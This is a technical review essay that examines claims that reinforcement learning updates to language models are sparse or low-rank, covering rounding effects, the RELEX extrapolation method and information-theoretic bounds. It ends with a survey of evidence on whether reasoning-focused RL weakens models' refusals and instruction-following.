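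Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, found that at each step about 99% of the weights receive a non-zero gradient, yet about 99% of the rounded weights stay the same. They trained at a learning rate of 0.000003, which is roughly how far Adam, the usual optimiser, moves a weight in one step. A weight of 0.02 has to move by about 0.00008 before its rounded value changes, which takes about 26 steps in the same direction.

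Measurements on a larger model show the same pattern. Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SparseRL-Sync*, trained a 30-billion-weight Qwen3 model with GRPO and compared the weights before and after each step. In the 32-bit copy, 99.5% of the weights had changed, compared with only 0.6% in bfloat16 and fewer than 0.1% in a coarser 8-bit format. RL therefore moves nearly every weight, not just a small subnetwork, but most changes in a single step are too small to appear in bfloat16. These changes accumulate over a run, so whole-run comparisons show far more changed weights.

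The fixed tolerance that Mukherjee and colleagues used exaggerates the sparsity further. For a weight smaller than about 0.002, one step on the bfloat16 scale is less than their tolerance of 0.00001, so their rule can count a real change as no change. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) raises this objection and uses a tolerance proportional to the size of each weight. In its set of models, RL still left more weights unchanged than supervised fine-tuning did (36% to 92%, against 0.6% to 19%), but in several models RL changed more than half of the weights.

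Rounding affects the rank as well. Take a 2 × 2 update and round its entries to whole numbers:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0.6\\ 0.6 & 0.36\end{pmatrix}\;\longrightarrow\;\begin{pmatrix}1 & 1\\ 1 & 0\end{pmatrix}$$

The left matrix has rank 1, because its second row is 0.6 times its first. The right matrix has rank 2, with 13% of its energy outside its leading direction. Rounding could likewise make a large rank-1 update look almost full-rank in a published checkpoint. Repeating the decomposition on the 32-bit copy would show how much of the measured rank, and of the energy in the weaker directions, comes from rounding.

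### One spike and a long tail

Ye and colleagues plotted the singular values of each linear layer's update in descending order. The first value is much larger than the second. The next few fall quickly, and the rest decline slowly along a nearly straight line. Ye and colleagues give no energy share for the first direction but report that the tail holds almost all the energy. That is consistent with Cai and colleagues' figure for DAPO, which implies that the first direction holds just under 4%.

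The regular decline in the singular values doesn't show that training produced the tail systematically, as Ye and colleagues infer, because random noise has a regular spectrum too. In a large square matrix of independent random entries, the sorted singular values fall steeply at first and then almost in a straight line, as the quarter-circle law of random matrix theory predicts. Adding one strong direction produces one singular value much larger than the rest. One useful direction plus pure noise would therefore give roughly the spectrum that Ye and colleagues describe.

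Singular values can't show whether the tail is noise, because they measure only the strength of each direction. A tail of learned directions could have the same values as a random one. Ye and colleagues also assign safety, robustness and "subtle feature alignment" to the tail. Since the spectrum can't support that claim either, the evidence has to come from how models behave when the tail is removed.

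A low energy share also makes the leading direction easy to overlook. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) reports that the updates of two RL models are nearly orthogonal in every layer, but they could still share a leading direction. If two updates had exactly the same rank-1 component, with 4% of the energy in each, and unrelated remainders, their cosine similarity would be only 0.04.

### Away from the starting model's strongest directions

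Zhu and colleagues report that RLVR "learns off the principals", where the principals are the strongest singular directions of the starting matrix W₀. This is compatible with the rank-1 result, because the update ΔW can have a strong leading direction of its own that lies well away from those of W₀.

They explain it with three "gates". The first limits the size of each step. On-policy training raises or lowers the probability of answers that the model already gives, so one step can change its output probabilities only slightly. If K is the limit on this change (measured as KL divergence, a standard distance between probability distributions) and μ is the lowest sensitivity of the outputs to movements of the weights, then for small steps, approximately,

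$$\lVert\Delta W\rVert_F\le\sqrt{2K/\mu}$$

Even without an explicit penalty for drift, the clipping in algorithms such as DAPO has a similar effect.

The second gate concerns where the step goes. Pretraining has given W₀ a definite structure, and a small step cannot disturb it much. The top k singular directions can rotate by an angle Θ of at most

$$\sin\Theta\le\frac{\lVert\Delta W\rVert_2}{\sigma_k(W_0)-\sigma_{k+1}(W_0)}$$

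where ‖ΔW‖₂ is the largest singular value of the step. No singular value of W₀ can change by more than ‖ΔW‖₂ either. Zhu and colleagues argue that the steps therefore favour directions of low curvature, in which the model's behaviour changes gently, and avoid the principal ones, which they take to have high curvature. The third gate is the rounding described above, which hides the smallest changes and makes the pattern look sparser than it is.

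The theory needs the update to avoid the strongest directions, but the two bounds, though correct, imply only that any small step leaves those directions roughly where they were. A small step lying entirely along the top direction of W₀ would satisfy both. The claim of avoidance depends on the link between principal directions and curvature. Zhu and colleagues didn't measure curvature, which they considered too computationally demanding for models that write long solutions, so the claim has to rest on their experiments.

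Zhu and colleagues compared the singular values and directions of weight matrices before and after training. RL left both almost unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning (SFT) shifted them substantially, including in a pair of 14-billion-parameter models with similar mathematics scores. Both also stayed nearly unchanged in models trained as agents and in models trained on human preferences. Update size alone could explain much of this difference, since SFT updates tend to be far larger than RL updates, and the models were matched on scores, not update size.

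They also rebuilt each starting matrix from its top singular directions and called the largest entries of the result "principal weights". RL changed fewer of these than expected by chance, and more of the weights that started small. Rounding would produce the same pattern, because a large weight needs a larger change before its stored value moves. Leaving out the principal weights that were small in W₀ further reduced the overlap between principal weights and changed weights, but rounding would also cause this.

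To test whether the starting model's structure causes the pattern, Zhu and colleagues altered two layers of a 4-billion-weight model without changing what the layers compute. They rotated some matrices so that the rotations cancel, and in one layer they also swapped the order of the attention heads. Normally, two training runs from the same model change many of the same positions. In the altered layers, the overlap with an unaltered run fell to chance, while elsewhere it stayed high. Zhu and colleagues treat this as strong causal evidence for the second gate. But a rotation also changes which individual entries are large or small, so if rounding caused the pattern, the overlap would collapse too. Swapping heads also moves the weights to new positions, so the overlap would disappear anyway unless the comparison moved them back.

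Their most useful experiment restricted training to chosen weights of a 1.5-billion-weight model. The scores are averages over four mathematics benchmarks.

| Weights that training could change | Share of weights | After 320 steps | After 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 57.4 | 58.6 |
| Principal | 50% | 53.8 | 55.4 |
| Non-principal | 50% | 55.4 | 56.9 |
| Small | 59% | 56.7 | 57.8 |
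| Non-principal or small | 74% | 56.2 | 58.4 |
| Random | 74% | 55.3 | 56.9 |

The non-principal half beat the principal half by about 1.5 points at both lengths, and it did as well as a random selection 50% larger. So it matters which weights training can change, though the effect is moderate and the table gives no margins of error. Training only the principal half still came within about 3.5 points of training everything, so "avoids" is too strong a word. RL makes somewhat better use of the non-principal weights. Rounding may also account for part of that difference, because the model computes with rounded weights, and small changes to a large weight have no effect until they add up.

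### RELEX and the direction of the path

Mukherjee, Ye and Zhu and their colleagues all examined the difference between two checkpoints. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training*, decomposed the whole path between them and found it "extremely low-rank". Their method, RELEX, predicts later checkpoints from the early part of a run. For each weight matrix, it works as follows:

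1. Save the matrix after every training step and subtract the starting matrix.
2. Flatten each difference into one long row. An m × n matrix gives a row of mn numbers.
3. Stack the rows in order of time, so that T steps give a table with T rows and mn columns.
4. Take the top right singular vector of this table, v₁. It has mn entries and is the single direction that best fits all the rows.
5. Project each row onto v₁, which gives one number per step, the coefficient c_t.
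6. Fit a straight line to these coefficients, c(t) = at + b.
7. Extend the line to a later step T′ and add c(T′)v₁, folded back into an m × n matrix, to the starting weights.

Wei and colleagues trained three Qwen models with GRPO for 500 steps on the MATH dataset. They gave RELEX the first 75 steps of the two smaller runs (15% of training) and the first 100 steps of the largest (20%). The table gives accuracy on MATH and includes two rival methods that use the same compute. These are AlphaRL, from Cai and colleagues, and weight extrapolation, which draws a straight line through two checkpoints without any decomposition.

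| Model | Start | Full training | RELEX | Weight extrapolation | AlphaRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 48.2 | 71.5 | 71.6 | 70.4 | 67.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 64.0 | 85.5 | 85.6 | 82.8 | 80.7 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 73.9 | 88.5 | 87.4 | 87.2 | 85.0 |

RELEX recovered all of the gain for the two smaller models and about 92% for the largest. AlphaRL recovered between 76% and 82%. This is the second outside comparison in which AlphaRL did worse than Cai and colleagues reported, and both came from groups promoting their own method. Wei and colleagues suggest that AlphaRL loses accuracy because it decomposes each checkpoint separately, so its leading direction can rotate from one checkpoint to the next.

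They also varied the design on the smallest model. Using the top five directions of the path instead of one lowered the score at step 500 from 71.6 to 70.6, and using ten lowered it to 70.5. Fitting each weight directly, without the decomposition, gave 70.7. Replacing the straight line with a cubic curve cut accuracy at step 500 to 0.1%, because cubic curves diverge quickly outside the range they were fitted to. A small neural network scored 72.1, slightly better than the line, but was worse at some earlier steps. One direction and a straight line are enough here, though the differences of about a point are too small to prove that the extra directions do harm.

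The choice of how many steps to observe matters more. Wei and colleagues tried four numbers for each model, and their main comparison uses the one that scored best at step 500, which favors the method. The 4-billion-weight model scored 85.6 at step 500 when RELEX observed 75 steps, but 83.7 when it observed 125. Extending the line too far can also ruin the model. The largest model fell to 50.4% at step 1,000 when RELEX observed 75 steps, and to 22.7% when it observed 50. A developer would need to check the predicted checkpoints before using one.

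The "rank-1" approximation that Wei and colleagues describe in RELEX uses a single direction of the update's path over time, v₁, which can have any rank once folded back into a matrix. RELEX therefore doesn't independently confirm that a rank-1 matrix is enough for reasoning. Suppose the update after t steps is t times the identity matrix. Every row of the stacked table is then a multiple of the same vector, so the path is exactly rank-1, yet the update has full rank at every step and all its singular values are equal. Conversely, each checkpoint's update could be a rank-1 matrix that points in a new direction every time, in which case the path would not be rank-1. Connecting the two results would require folding v₁ back into a matrix, keeping only its leading singular direction, and testing the resulting model.

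### How much of this would a random path show?

Part of the evidence that the path is simple comes from how the table is built. Each row is the total change so far, so neighbouring rows share most of their content, and one direction will fit them fairly well however erratic the training was. In a baseline random walk, where every step adds an independent random vector of the same average size in a space with far more dimensions than steps, the first direction holds 8/π², or about 81%, of the table's total energy. Its coefficient rises along the first quarter of a sine wave, which looks quite straight.

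The next table compares Wei and colleagues' measurements on the 1.5-billion-weight model with the values calculated for such a walk. The last four rows compare the RELEX prediction, made from 75 steps, with the real update.

| | Measured | Random walk |
|---|---|---|
| First direction's share of the energy in the top five | 81.4% (one matrix) | 84.5% |
| Fit of a straight line to the coefficient (R²) | above 0.98 for most matrices | 0.96 |
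| Cosine with the real update at step 100 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| Cosine with the real update at step 500 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Length relative to the real update at step 100 | 1.26 | 1.17 |
| Length relative to the real update at step 500 | 2.70 | 2.47 |

The agreement is close enough that these measurements aren't evidence of an unusually simple path. Still, training is not a random walk. If it were, moving further along v₁ would not improve the model, but the smallest model's score rose from 67.8 at predicted step 100 to 71.6 at predicted step 500. Each step probably contains a small consistent part and a larger erratic part, and RELEX magnifies both. The consistent part improves the model's reasoning, while the erratic part does little harm until it grows too large. This would also explain why accuracy collapses when RELEX extrapolates too far.

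By step 500, the RELEX model is more than twice as far from the starting weights as the fully trained model, and in a largely different direction, but it solves about as many problems. Most of the weight changes from training are evidently unnecessary for the MATH score.

### Four meanings of "low-rank"

The claim that RL updates are low-rank can mean at least four things, and the answer differs for each.

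| Meaning | What it counts | Does it hold for RL updates? |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical rank | Non-zero singular values of ΔW | No. The rank is above 99% of the maximum, partly because of rounding. |
| Energy | How much of the size of ΔW lies in its first few directions | No. The first direction stands out, but the tail holds almost all the energy. |
| Rank sufficient for a task | Directions of ΔW needed to keep a given score | Yes for reasoning, where one rescaled direction per matrix is nearly enough. Other abilities, such as instruction-following, may need more. |
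| Rank of the path | Directions needed to describe the movement of ΔW over time | Largely yes, but a random walk would look almost as simple. |

Only the third question concerns what the model can do, and its answer always depends on the test used. The remainder's large share of the energy doesn't make it important. The rank of the path doesn't show whether the remainder is important either, because a single path direction can include both the rank-1 component and the remainder.

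## Why would RL concentrate its effect in so few directions?

An explanation of the rank-1 result has to account for why one rescaled direction per matrix is enough after RL but not after SFT. Possible causes that researchers have proposed include the form of the gradient, how little a model can learn from a reward, RL's use of the model's own text for training, and a tendency of RL to mostly make existing solutions more likely. The explanation based on the model's own text has the best experimental support, but its main experiments measured forgetting, not rank.

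### The gradient of one token

Ye and colleagues argue from the way a single token changes a weight matrix. For a layer h = Wx, let π be the probability that the model gives to a sampled token, and let δ be the error signal, the list of numbers showing how fast log π rises as each entry of h rises. If W changes by a small amount dW, then h changes by dW x, so

$$d\log\pi=\delta^{\top}(dW)\,x\qquad\Longrightarrow\qquad\nabla_W\log\pi=\delta x^{\top}$$

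Each token's gradient is an outer product, a column vector times a row vector, so it has rank 1. RL multiplies this gradient by the answer's advantage, a single number that doesn't change the rank, and then averages over all the tokens. Ye and colleagues conclude that this "supports the rank-1 dominance in RLVR".

Averaging doesn't preserve rank, though. Take two tokens whose error signals are perpendicular and whose inputs are too:

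$$\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Every matrix is a sum of outer products, as the SVD shows, so we can't infer that an update has low rank from the fact that it is such a sum. A sum of two outer products can have rank 2 and two equal singular values, in which case it has no single leading direction. In Cai and colleagues' runs, each optimisation step drew on 512 answers of up to 20,480 tokens, which gives far more outer products than a matrix has dimensions.

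Even for one token, the gradient is a single outer product only for some weight matrices. W acts at every position, and attention in later layers carries the results forward, so a token's probability also depends on what W produced at earlier positions. The gradient is then a sum of outer products, one per position. The gradient is a single outer product for the feed-forward matrices of the last layer, because no later attention mixes the positions.

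The derivation also holds for SFT, with every advantage set to 1. In an appendix, Ye and colleagues describe RLVR as signed, weighted SFT on sampled tokens. The derivation therefore implies the same concentration for SFT, even though SFT fails the rank-1 test.

The signs may matter more than the outer products. Suppose a fraction p of the answers to a question are correct. Let M₊ be the average outer product over the correct answers and M₋ the average over the wrong ones. Leaving out clipping and any drift penalty, the GRPO gradient for that question is

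$$\sqrt{p(1-p)}\,\left(M_{+}-M_{-}\right)$$

Subtracting M₋ from M₊ cancels whatever correct and wrong answers have in common. SFT has no M₋ to subtract. If correct answers differ from wrong ones mainly in one respect, such as how they begin, M₊ − M₋ could be close to rank 1 even though M₊ isn't. The algebra doesn't guarantee this, but comparing the singular values of M₊ with those of M₊ − M₋ would test it.

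The concentration is modest. Ye and colleagues list the matrices of one RL-trained model, Qwen2.5-7B-R1, in which the second singular value of the update is at most 70% of the first. The list includes only 20 of the model's 196 matrices of this type, so in about 90% of them the second direction is more than 70% as strong as the first. It is therefore more puzzling that one direction is enough than that RL uses so few.

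### How much can a reward teach?

*LoRA Without Regret*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, compares how much information a model gets from SFT and RL. In SFT the model can learn from every token, while in RL it gets a single reward at the end of an answer.

The argument treats each episode, meaning one answer and its reward, as a message about an unknown reward function R. The simplest policy-gradient update is G = S × Adv, where S is the gradient of the log-probability of the model's own answer and Adv is the advantage. The model could have calculated S without knowing anything about R, so all the news about R is in the advantage:

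$$I(G;R\mid\text{history})\le H(\mathrm{Adv})$$

The left side is the information the update contains about the reward function, and the right side is the entropy of the advantage, which measures how unpredictable the advantage is. If an answer can only be right or wrong, the entropy is at most one bit.

One of the company's own runs used about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 answers each, so the rewards supplied at most 320,000 bits. Assuming the answers averaged 1,000 tokens, the model wrote 320 million tokens. Language models typically have a loss of about one bit per token on their training text, so SFT on the same amount of text could supply up to 320 million bits, a thousand times as much. Rank-1 adapters on every matrix of the run's 8-billion-weight Llama model have about 3 million trainable numbers in total. At two bits per number, an estimate from earlier work on how much networks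 can memorise, they could hold 6 million bits, about 19 times what the rewards could supply and about a fiftieth of what the supervised text could.

These figures are upper bounds. One bit per answer assumes the model gets half its answers right. At 90% the entropy is 0.47 bits, which would reduce the total to about 150,000 bits, and a problem the model always or never solves contributes no information. The supervised figure is the information needed to memorise the text word for word, which is more than a model needs to learn a general skill from it. Thinking Machines also limit the claim to policy-gradient methods, since an RL algorithm that learned to predict its environment could extract more information from each episode.

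The argument explains why a rank-1 adapter has enough capacity for RL, and in the company's experiments such adapters matched full fine-tuning on mathematics. But the argument doesn't explain why unrestricted training would produce a useful leading direction, because the amount of information in an update doesn't determine its rank. For example, if a coin toss decides whether to add or subtract a fixed full-rank matrix, the update contains only one bit of information about the coin but has full rank.

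The formula for G suggests that a long tail of weak directions could come from random sampling. S is large and varied because it depends on every token the model happened to write, while the advantage contributes only a weight and a sign, so much of each update is due to chance. Averaged over many answers, the random parts should partly cancel and leave something like noise spread over many directions, while the consistent part stands out.

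On-policy distillation fits this account. The teacher gives feedback on every token, so each answer can supply far more information than a reward does, and a single direction recovers much less of the final score than it does for RL. DPO fits less well, because its rank-1 component wasn't enough to recover the final score either, even though Cai and colleagues trained it on only about 10,000 preference pairs, each with a label worth at most one bit. But the answers in those pairs came from outside the model, so their text may also have been informative, and the bound doesn't cover that case.

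### Training on the model's own text

RL also differs from SFT in that the model generates its own training text. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, argue that this keeps the trained model close to the starting one. For example, suppose a model answers a question wrongly 60% of the time, correctly with method A 30% of the time, and correctly with method B 10% of the time. Rewarding correct answers removes the wrong ones and, in the ideal case, keeps the ratio of A to B the same, which gives 75% for A and 25% for B. If an SFT dataset contains only method B, the model ends up using B 100% of the time. Both trained models are always right, but their KL divergence from the starting model is 0.92 with RL and 2.30 with SFT. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, policy-gradient training converges to the perfect solution closest to the starting model. They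 acknowledge that neural networks don't strictly meet those conditions.

Their measure of distance in the experiments reverses the roles of the two models:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\tau}\left[\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\,\Vert\,\pi(\cdot\mid x)\right)\right]$$

Here τ is the new task, π₀ is the starting model, and π is the trained model. The measure uses only prompts from the new task, yet it predicts how much the trained model forgets about other tasks.

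In their main experiment, Shenfeld and colleagues trained the 3-billion-weight Qwen2.5 instruction model with either GRPO or SFT on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use. They used no explicit penalty for drift. For each method and task, they trained models under many settings, then compared the best trade-offs between accuracy on the new task and average performance on six general benchmarks, including IFEval. The RL models improved on the new task with almost no loss elsewhere. The SFT models lost old abilities as they improved, most sharply in mathematics.

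RL trains on the model's own answers and makes the wrong ones less likely. A further experiment on the chemistry task separated these two features. Training only on the model's own correct answers gave much the same trade-off as GRPO, while SimPO, which makes wrong answers from another model less likely, behaved like SFT. The trade-off therefore depended on where the answers came from rather than on the use of negative examples.

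Shenfeld and colleagues then tried to make SFT forget less than RL. They used a small image classifier, for which they could calculate the labels that solve the new task with the least possible KL divergence. SFT on those labels caused less forgetting than RL. In the same setting, a model trained by SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained model matched its teacher's trade-off. These results are good evidence that forgetting depends on the model's final behaviour rather than on the algorithm used to train it.

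The evidence is stronger in the small classifier than in language models. A curve based on KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in the classifier and 71% in the language models. The measures of weight change explained 34% to 58% in the classifier.

None of this predicts a low-rank update. Two models can behave almost identically on a task while their weights differ in every direction, and Shenfeld and colleagues report that all the training methods they checked produced full-rank updates. Cai and colleagues nevertheless cite this work to explain their own result. They reason that RL makes small corrections to what the model can already do, so its updates concentrate in a few directions. *RL's Razor* supports the claim about small corrections, but the link from small corrections to few directions is a conjecture.

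### Small updates, own text or the reward?

Cai and colleagues' comparison of training methods could in principle show which feature of RL matters. The table lists the update sizes alongside two features of each method.

| Training | Source of the text | Feedback | Update norm | Relative to RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL (DAPO) | The model itself | One reward per answer | 0.01 | 1 |
| DPO | Outside | One preference per pair | 0.79 | 79 |
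| On-policy distillation | The model itself | Teacher's probabilities for each token | 1.46 | 146 |
| SFT | Outside | The given text | 10.75 | 1,075 |
| Ordinary distillation | Outside | The given text | 21.24 | 2,124 |

On-policy text can't fully explain the low rank of RL updates. On-policy distillation also trains the model on its own text, but its update is 146 times as large as RL's, and its rank-1 component isn't sufficient. DPO uses outside text, yet its update is smaller than that of on-policy distillation. Cai and colleagues attribute the low rank partly to on-policy sampling and partly to mechanisms that limit how far the model drifts, but their table lists both features for on-policy distillation as well as RL. An explicit KL penalty isn't necessary either, because the rank-1 component was sufficient both in their GRPO runs, which had one, and in their DAPO runs, which didn't.

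The remaining possible explanations are the reward and the size of the update, and this comparison isn't enough to separate them. A sparse reward might produce a consistent direction, or any sufficiently small change might be easy to replace with a single amplified direction. The rank-1 models scored worse when the updates were larger, which favours the second explanation, but the methods also differed in their training data and other settings.

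The learning rate is one such difference. Cai and colleagues used 0.00001 for SFT and 0.000001 for RL. Adam's steps depend on the learning rate and hardly on the gradient's size, so the learning rates account for a factor of 10, while a weak signal doesn't by itself lead to a small update. The agreement between steps also matters. After T steps, a weight has moved about T times the learning rate if the steps agree, but only about √T times if they are unrelated. Over 100 steps, better agreement between the SFT steps could therefore account for up to another factor of 10. Together, the two could explain a factor of up to 100 in the thousandfold gap, before allowing for any difference in the number of steps. The runs also had different stopping rules, one based on loss and the other on reward.

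Shenfeld and colleagues handled this better by trying overlapping ranges of learning rates for RL and SFT, so their result on forgetting is unlikely to be a side effect of the learning rate. A comparable test for the rank-1 result would train a model by SFT on its own correct answers, with the same learning rate and number of steps as an RL run, and then extract the rank-1 component. If that component recovered the gain, the rank-1 result would not require negative examples or anything else specific to the RL algorithm. Running SFT on answers from another source, and stopping when the update reached the same size, would show whether a small update is enough by itself.

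### Does RL add ability or make existing solutions likelier?

It would be less surprising for RL's effect to be concentrated in a single direction if RL mainly selected among things the model could already do. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), by Yue, Chen and colleagues, is the best-known argument for this view. According to Cai and colleagues, it concludes that RL makes sampling more efficient without directly improving reasoning ability.

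The debate turns on a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability q, independently of the others, then

$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-q)^k$$

RL can make a model much more useful while reducing the range of problems it can solve. For example, a starting model might solve each of two test problems 5% of the time, and after RL solve one 90% of the time and the other never. Its average success rate with one attempt rises from 5% to 45%. But with 100 attempts per problem, the starting model's average chance of solving a problem at least once is 99.4%, and the trained model's is only 50%.

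Pass@k has a weakness when answers are easy to guess. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. A correct answer among hundreds of attempts may not reflect correct reasoning, so a high score for the starting model can overstate how many problems it can already solve by reasoning.

Ye and colleagues claim that their experiment, in which they repeatedly cut the update back to its rank-1 component, supports the selection view. Ordinary GRPO earned much higher rewards during training than this variant, but its test accuracy was only slightly higher. They call this "implicit reward overfitting" and suggest that the discarded directions had over-optimised the model's sampling on the training problems. The hypothesis is reasonable, but showing that the solutions were already available to the starting model would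 require a comparison with what that model can produce, not just a gap between training and test scores.

Cai and colleagues made a comparison closer to this by measuring how predictable the RL-trained model's solutions were to the starting model. Those solutions were about as predictable as the starting model's own, while solutions from models trained by SFT or distillation were much less so. This fits their finding that the first 20 tokens from a rank-1 model are enough to put the starting model on the right track. However, average predictability can hide a few decisive tokens. If ten tokens in a 1,000-token solution each have a probability of 1%, they increase perplexity, the usual measure of unpredictability, by only about 5%, even though the chance of sampling all ten is 1 in 10²⁰.

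The model in the poker run won only 3% of its games early in training, probably because it made illegal moves or gave its answers in the wrong format. Kuhn Poker is largely a game of chance, so even a player making random legal moves should win far more often than that. Some of the gain may therefore have come from learning to make legal moves in the right format, which a small change could plausibly achieve, so the run is not a clear counterexample.

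The information argument doesn't settle the matter either. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a blog post, describes RL's success as puzzling given arguments that it can impart only a tiny number of bits and can only bring out behaviours already in the base model. The second claim doesn't follow from the first. The 320,000 bits in the mathematics run are 40 kilobytes, enough for more than 6,000 words of plain text, and a text of that length could describe a new method of solving problems.

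There is also no sharp line between existing and new abilities. Suppose a hard problem requires two unusual steps, and the starting model takes each with a probability of 1%. It solves the problem once in 10,000 attempts. RL can reward each step separately on easier problems that require only one of them. If this raises both probabilities to 50%, the model solves the hard problem a quarter of the time. The starting model could already take both steps, but it had practically no ability to solve the problem. A rank-1 update could produce this improvement if the same direction made both steps more likely, so even a very simple update could add a substantial new ability.

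## Does reasoning RL by itself weaken refusals or instruction-following?

To judge whether the remainder preserves an ability, we need to know how the full update affects it. If full RL on mathematics leaves refusals unchanged, a rank-1 model that refuses less has lost an ability that full RL preserved. If full RL already weakens refusals, training itself accounts for part of the rank-1 model's loss. So far, RL that starts from an instruction-tuned model seems to weaken existing abilities only a little, and far less than SFT does. There is less evidence on refusals than on forgetting in general.

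### Where training starts

RL on mathematics can erode an instruction-tuned model's refusals and instruction-following. A base model has had little or no training in either, so if it scores badly after RL, it may never have had the ability.

In *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) tested models on 1,418 harmful prompts. RL made Qwen2.5-Math-7B safer, reducing the share of harmful answers from 60% to 51%. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave harmful answers only 15% of the time, but the gap between the two models was already there before RL.

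Comparisons of distilled models can also use the wrong baseline. Jia, Baracaldo and Liu (2025), in *Beyond SFT*, compared DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on AttaQ, a set of adversarial questions scored from 0 to 1 for harmlessness. On questions about deception, the distilled model scored 0.35 and the instruction-tuned one 0.91. But the distilled model was trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, not from the instruction-tuned model, so the gap doesn't measure how much harmlessness was lost in distillation.

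When the reward covers safety or instruction-following, any improvement shows that RL can teach these abilities, but it doesn't show that models keep them after RL on mathematics.

### A condition under which safety stays the same

Cho and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason why RLVR might leave safety alone. They treat each answer as following one of a finite number of "token paths", or patterns of response. For a given prompt, path r leads to a correct answer with probability g(r) and to a safe one with probability s(r). RLVR maximises the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model. The ideal solution multiplies the starting probability of each path by w(r) = exp(g(r)/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. The average safety then changes by

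$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{ideal}}[s]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{start}}[s]=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{start}}(s,w)}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{start}}[w]}$$

Safety therefore changes only if the paths that earn more reward are safer or less safe than the others. If safety and success are statistically independent, the covariance is zero and safety stays the same. If long, obliging answers earned more reward and were also less safe, safety would fall.

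The theorem is sound, but it treats each prompt separately. A request for malware has no checkable answer and doesn't appear in a mathematics training set, so only the KL term applies and the ideal model would respond exactly as before. A real network uses the same weights for every prompt, so training on equations can change its response to the malware request. If mathematics training weakened refusals, it would do so through these shared weights, which the theorem doesn't account for.

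Cho and colleagues also give a worst-case bound for prompts where independence fails. Safety can change by at most the square root of the χ² divergence between the two models. This bound is often too loose to be useful. Their 7-billion-weight runs used β = 0.0001, a penalty so weak that the ideal model would give almost only correct answers. If every path is either always right or always wrong, and the starting model is right with probability q, the bound is about √(1/q − 1). When q is one half or less, the bound is at least 1, which rules nothing out because a probability can't change by more than 1.

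### Refusals after RL on mathematics and code

Cho and colleagues compared six RL-trained models and two SFT models with their starting models, using five sets of harmful prompts that covered hate speech, physical safety and other topics. They used a classifier from HarmBench, a standard safety benchmark, to label each answer as harmful or not. On average, the rate of harmful answers fell by 3.2 percentage points after RL and rose by 24.75 points after SFT.

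Separating the runs by starting model gives a less reassuring picture. The table weights every prompt equally, and the changes come from unrounded figures.

| Starting model | Training | Harmful answers before | After | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RL, mathematics (REINFORCE++) | 59.8% | 39.4% | −20.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RL, mathematics (GRPO) | 59.8% | 51.0% | −8.8 |
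| Qwen2.5-7B | RL, mathematics | 26.0% | 28.6% | +2.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RL, code | 14.5% | 15.2% | +0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RL, mathematics | 14.5% | 16.9% | +2.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | RL, mathematics | 9.8% | 13.8% | +4.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT (OpenThinker) | 9.8% | 25.0% | +15.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT (s1.1) | 9.8% | 44.1% | +34.3 |

The average improvement comes entirely from the two runs on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which was not very safe to begin with. All three instruction-tuned models became slightly more harmful, though the change in the two 7-billion-parameter models may be due to chance. The 32-billion-parameter model's rate of harmful responses on BeaverTails, the largest prompt set, rose from 9.9% to 15.7%, or about four standard errors, while its rates on the other four sets hardly changed. Cho and colleagues tested for a loss of safety across all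 the models together, so the improvement in the two Qwen2.5-Math-7B runs hid this rise.

The comparison with SFT is also biased in RL's favour. The three 32-billion-weight runs started from the same model, but RL barely improved its mathematics. Its MATH-500 score rose from 81.6 to 82.2, and it solved one more of the 30 AIME24 problems. The SFT models reached 93.2 and 91.6 on MATH-500 and solved more than half of AIME24. RL lowered the 7-billion-weight instruction-tuned model's MATH-500 score by a point. These runs can't show whether an instruction-tuned model would keep refusing after RL that greatly improved its reasoning.

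Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, avoided this problem because their RL runs produced large gains. They trained instruction-tuned models on Countdown, the number puzzle that Ye and colleagues also used, then tested them on IFEval, MMLU (knowledge), MATH (mathematics), and two safety tests, WildJailbreak and WildGuardTest.

| Starting model | Training | Gain on Countdown | Average change on the other five |
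|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | GRPO | +60.4 | +0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | SFT | +25.5 | −36.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | GRPO | +29.2 | +0.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | SFT | +10.4 | −29.2 |

RL taught the puzzle better than SFT did, without lowering the average score on the five other benchmarks. This is the best evidence that full RL from an instruction-tuned model does almost no harm to other abilities, and it agrees with Shenfeld and colleagues' results on six general benchmarks. But the average could hide a loss on one benchmark. If one safety score fell by 10 points, the other four would need to rise by about 3 points each to give the Llama result, and practice at arithmetic could plausibly raise at least the MATH score.

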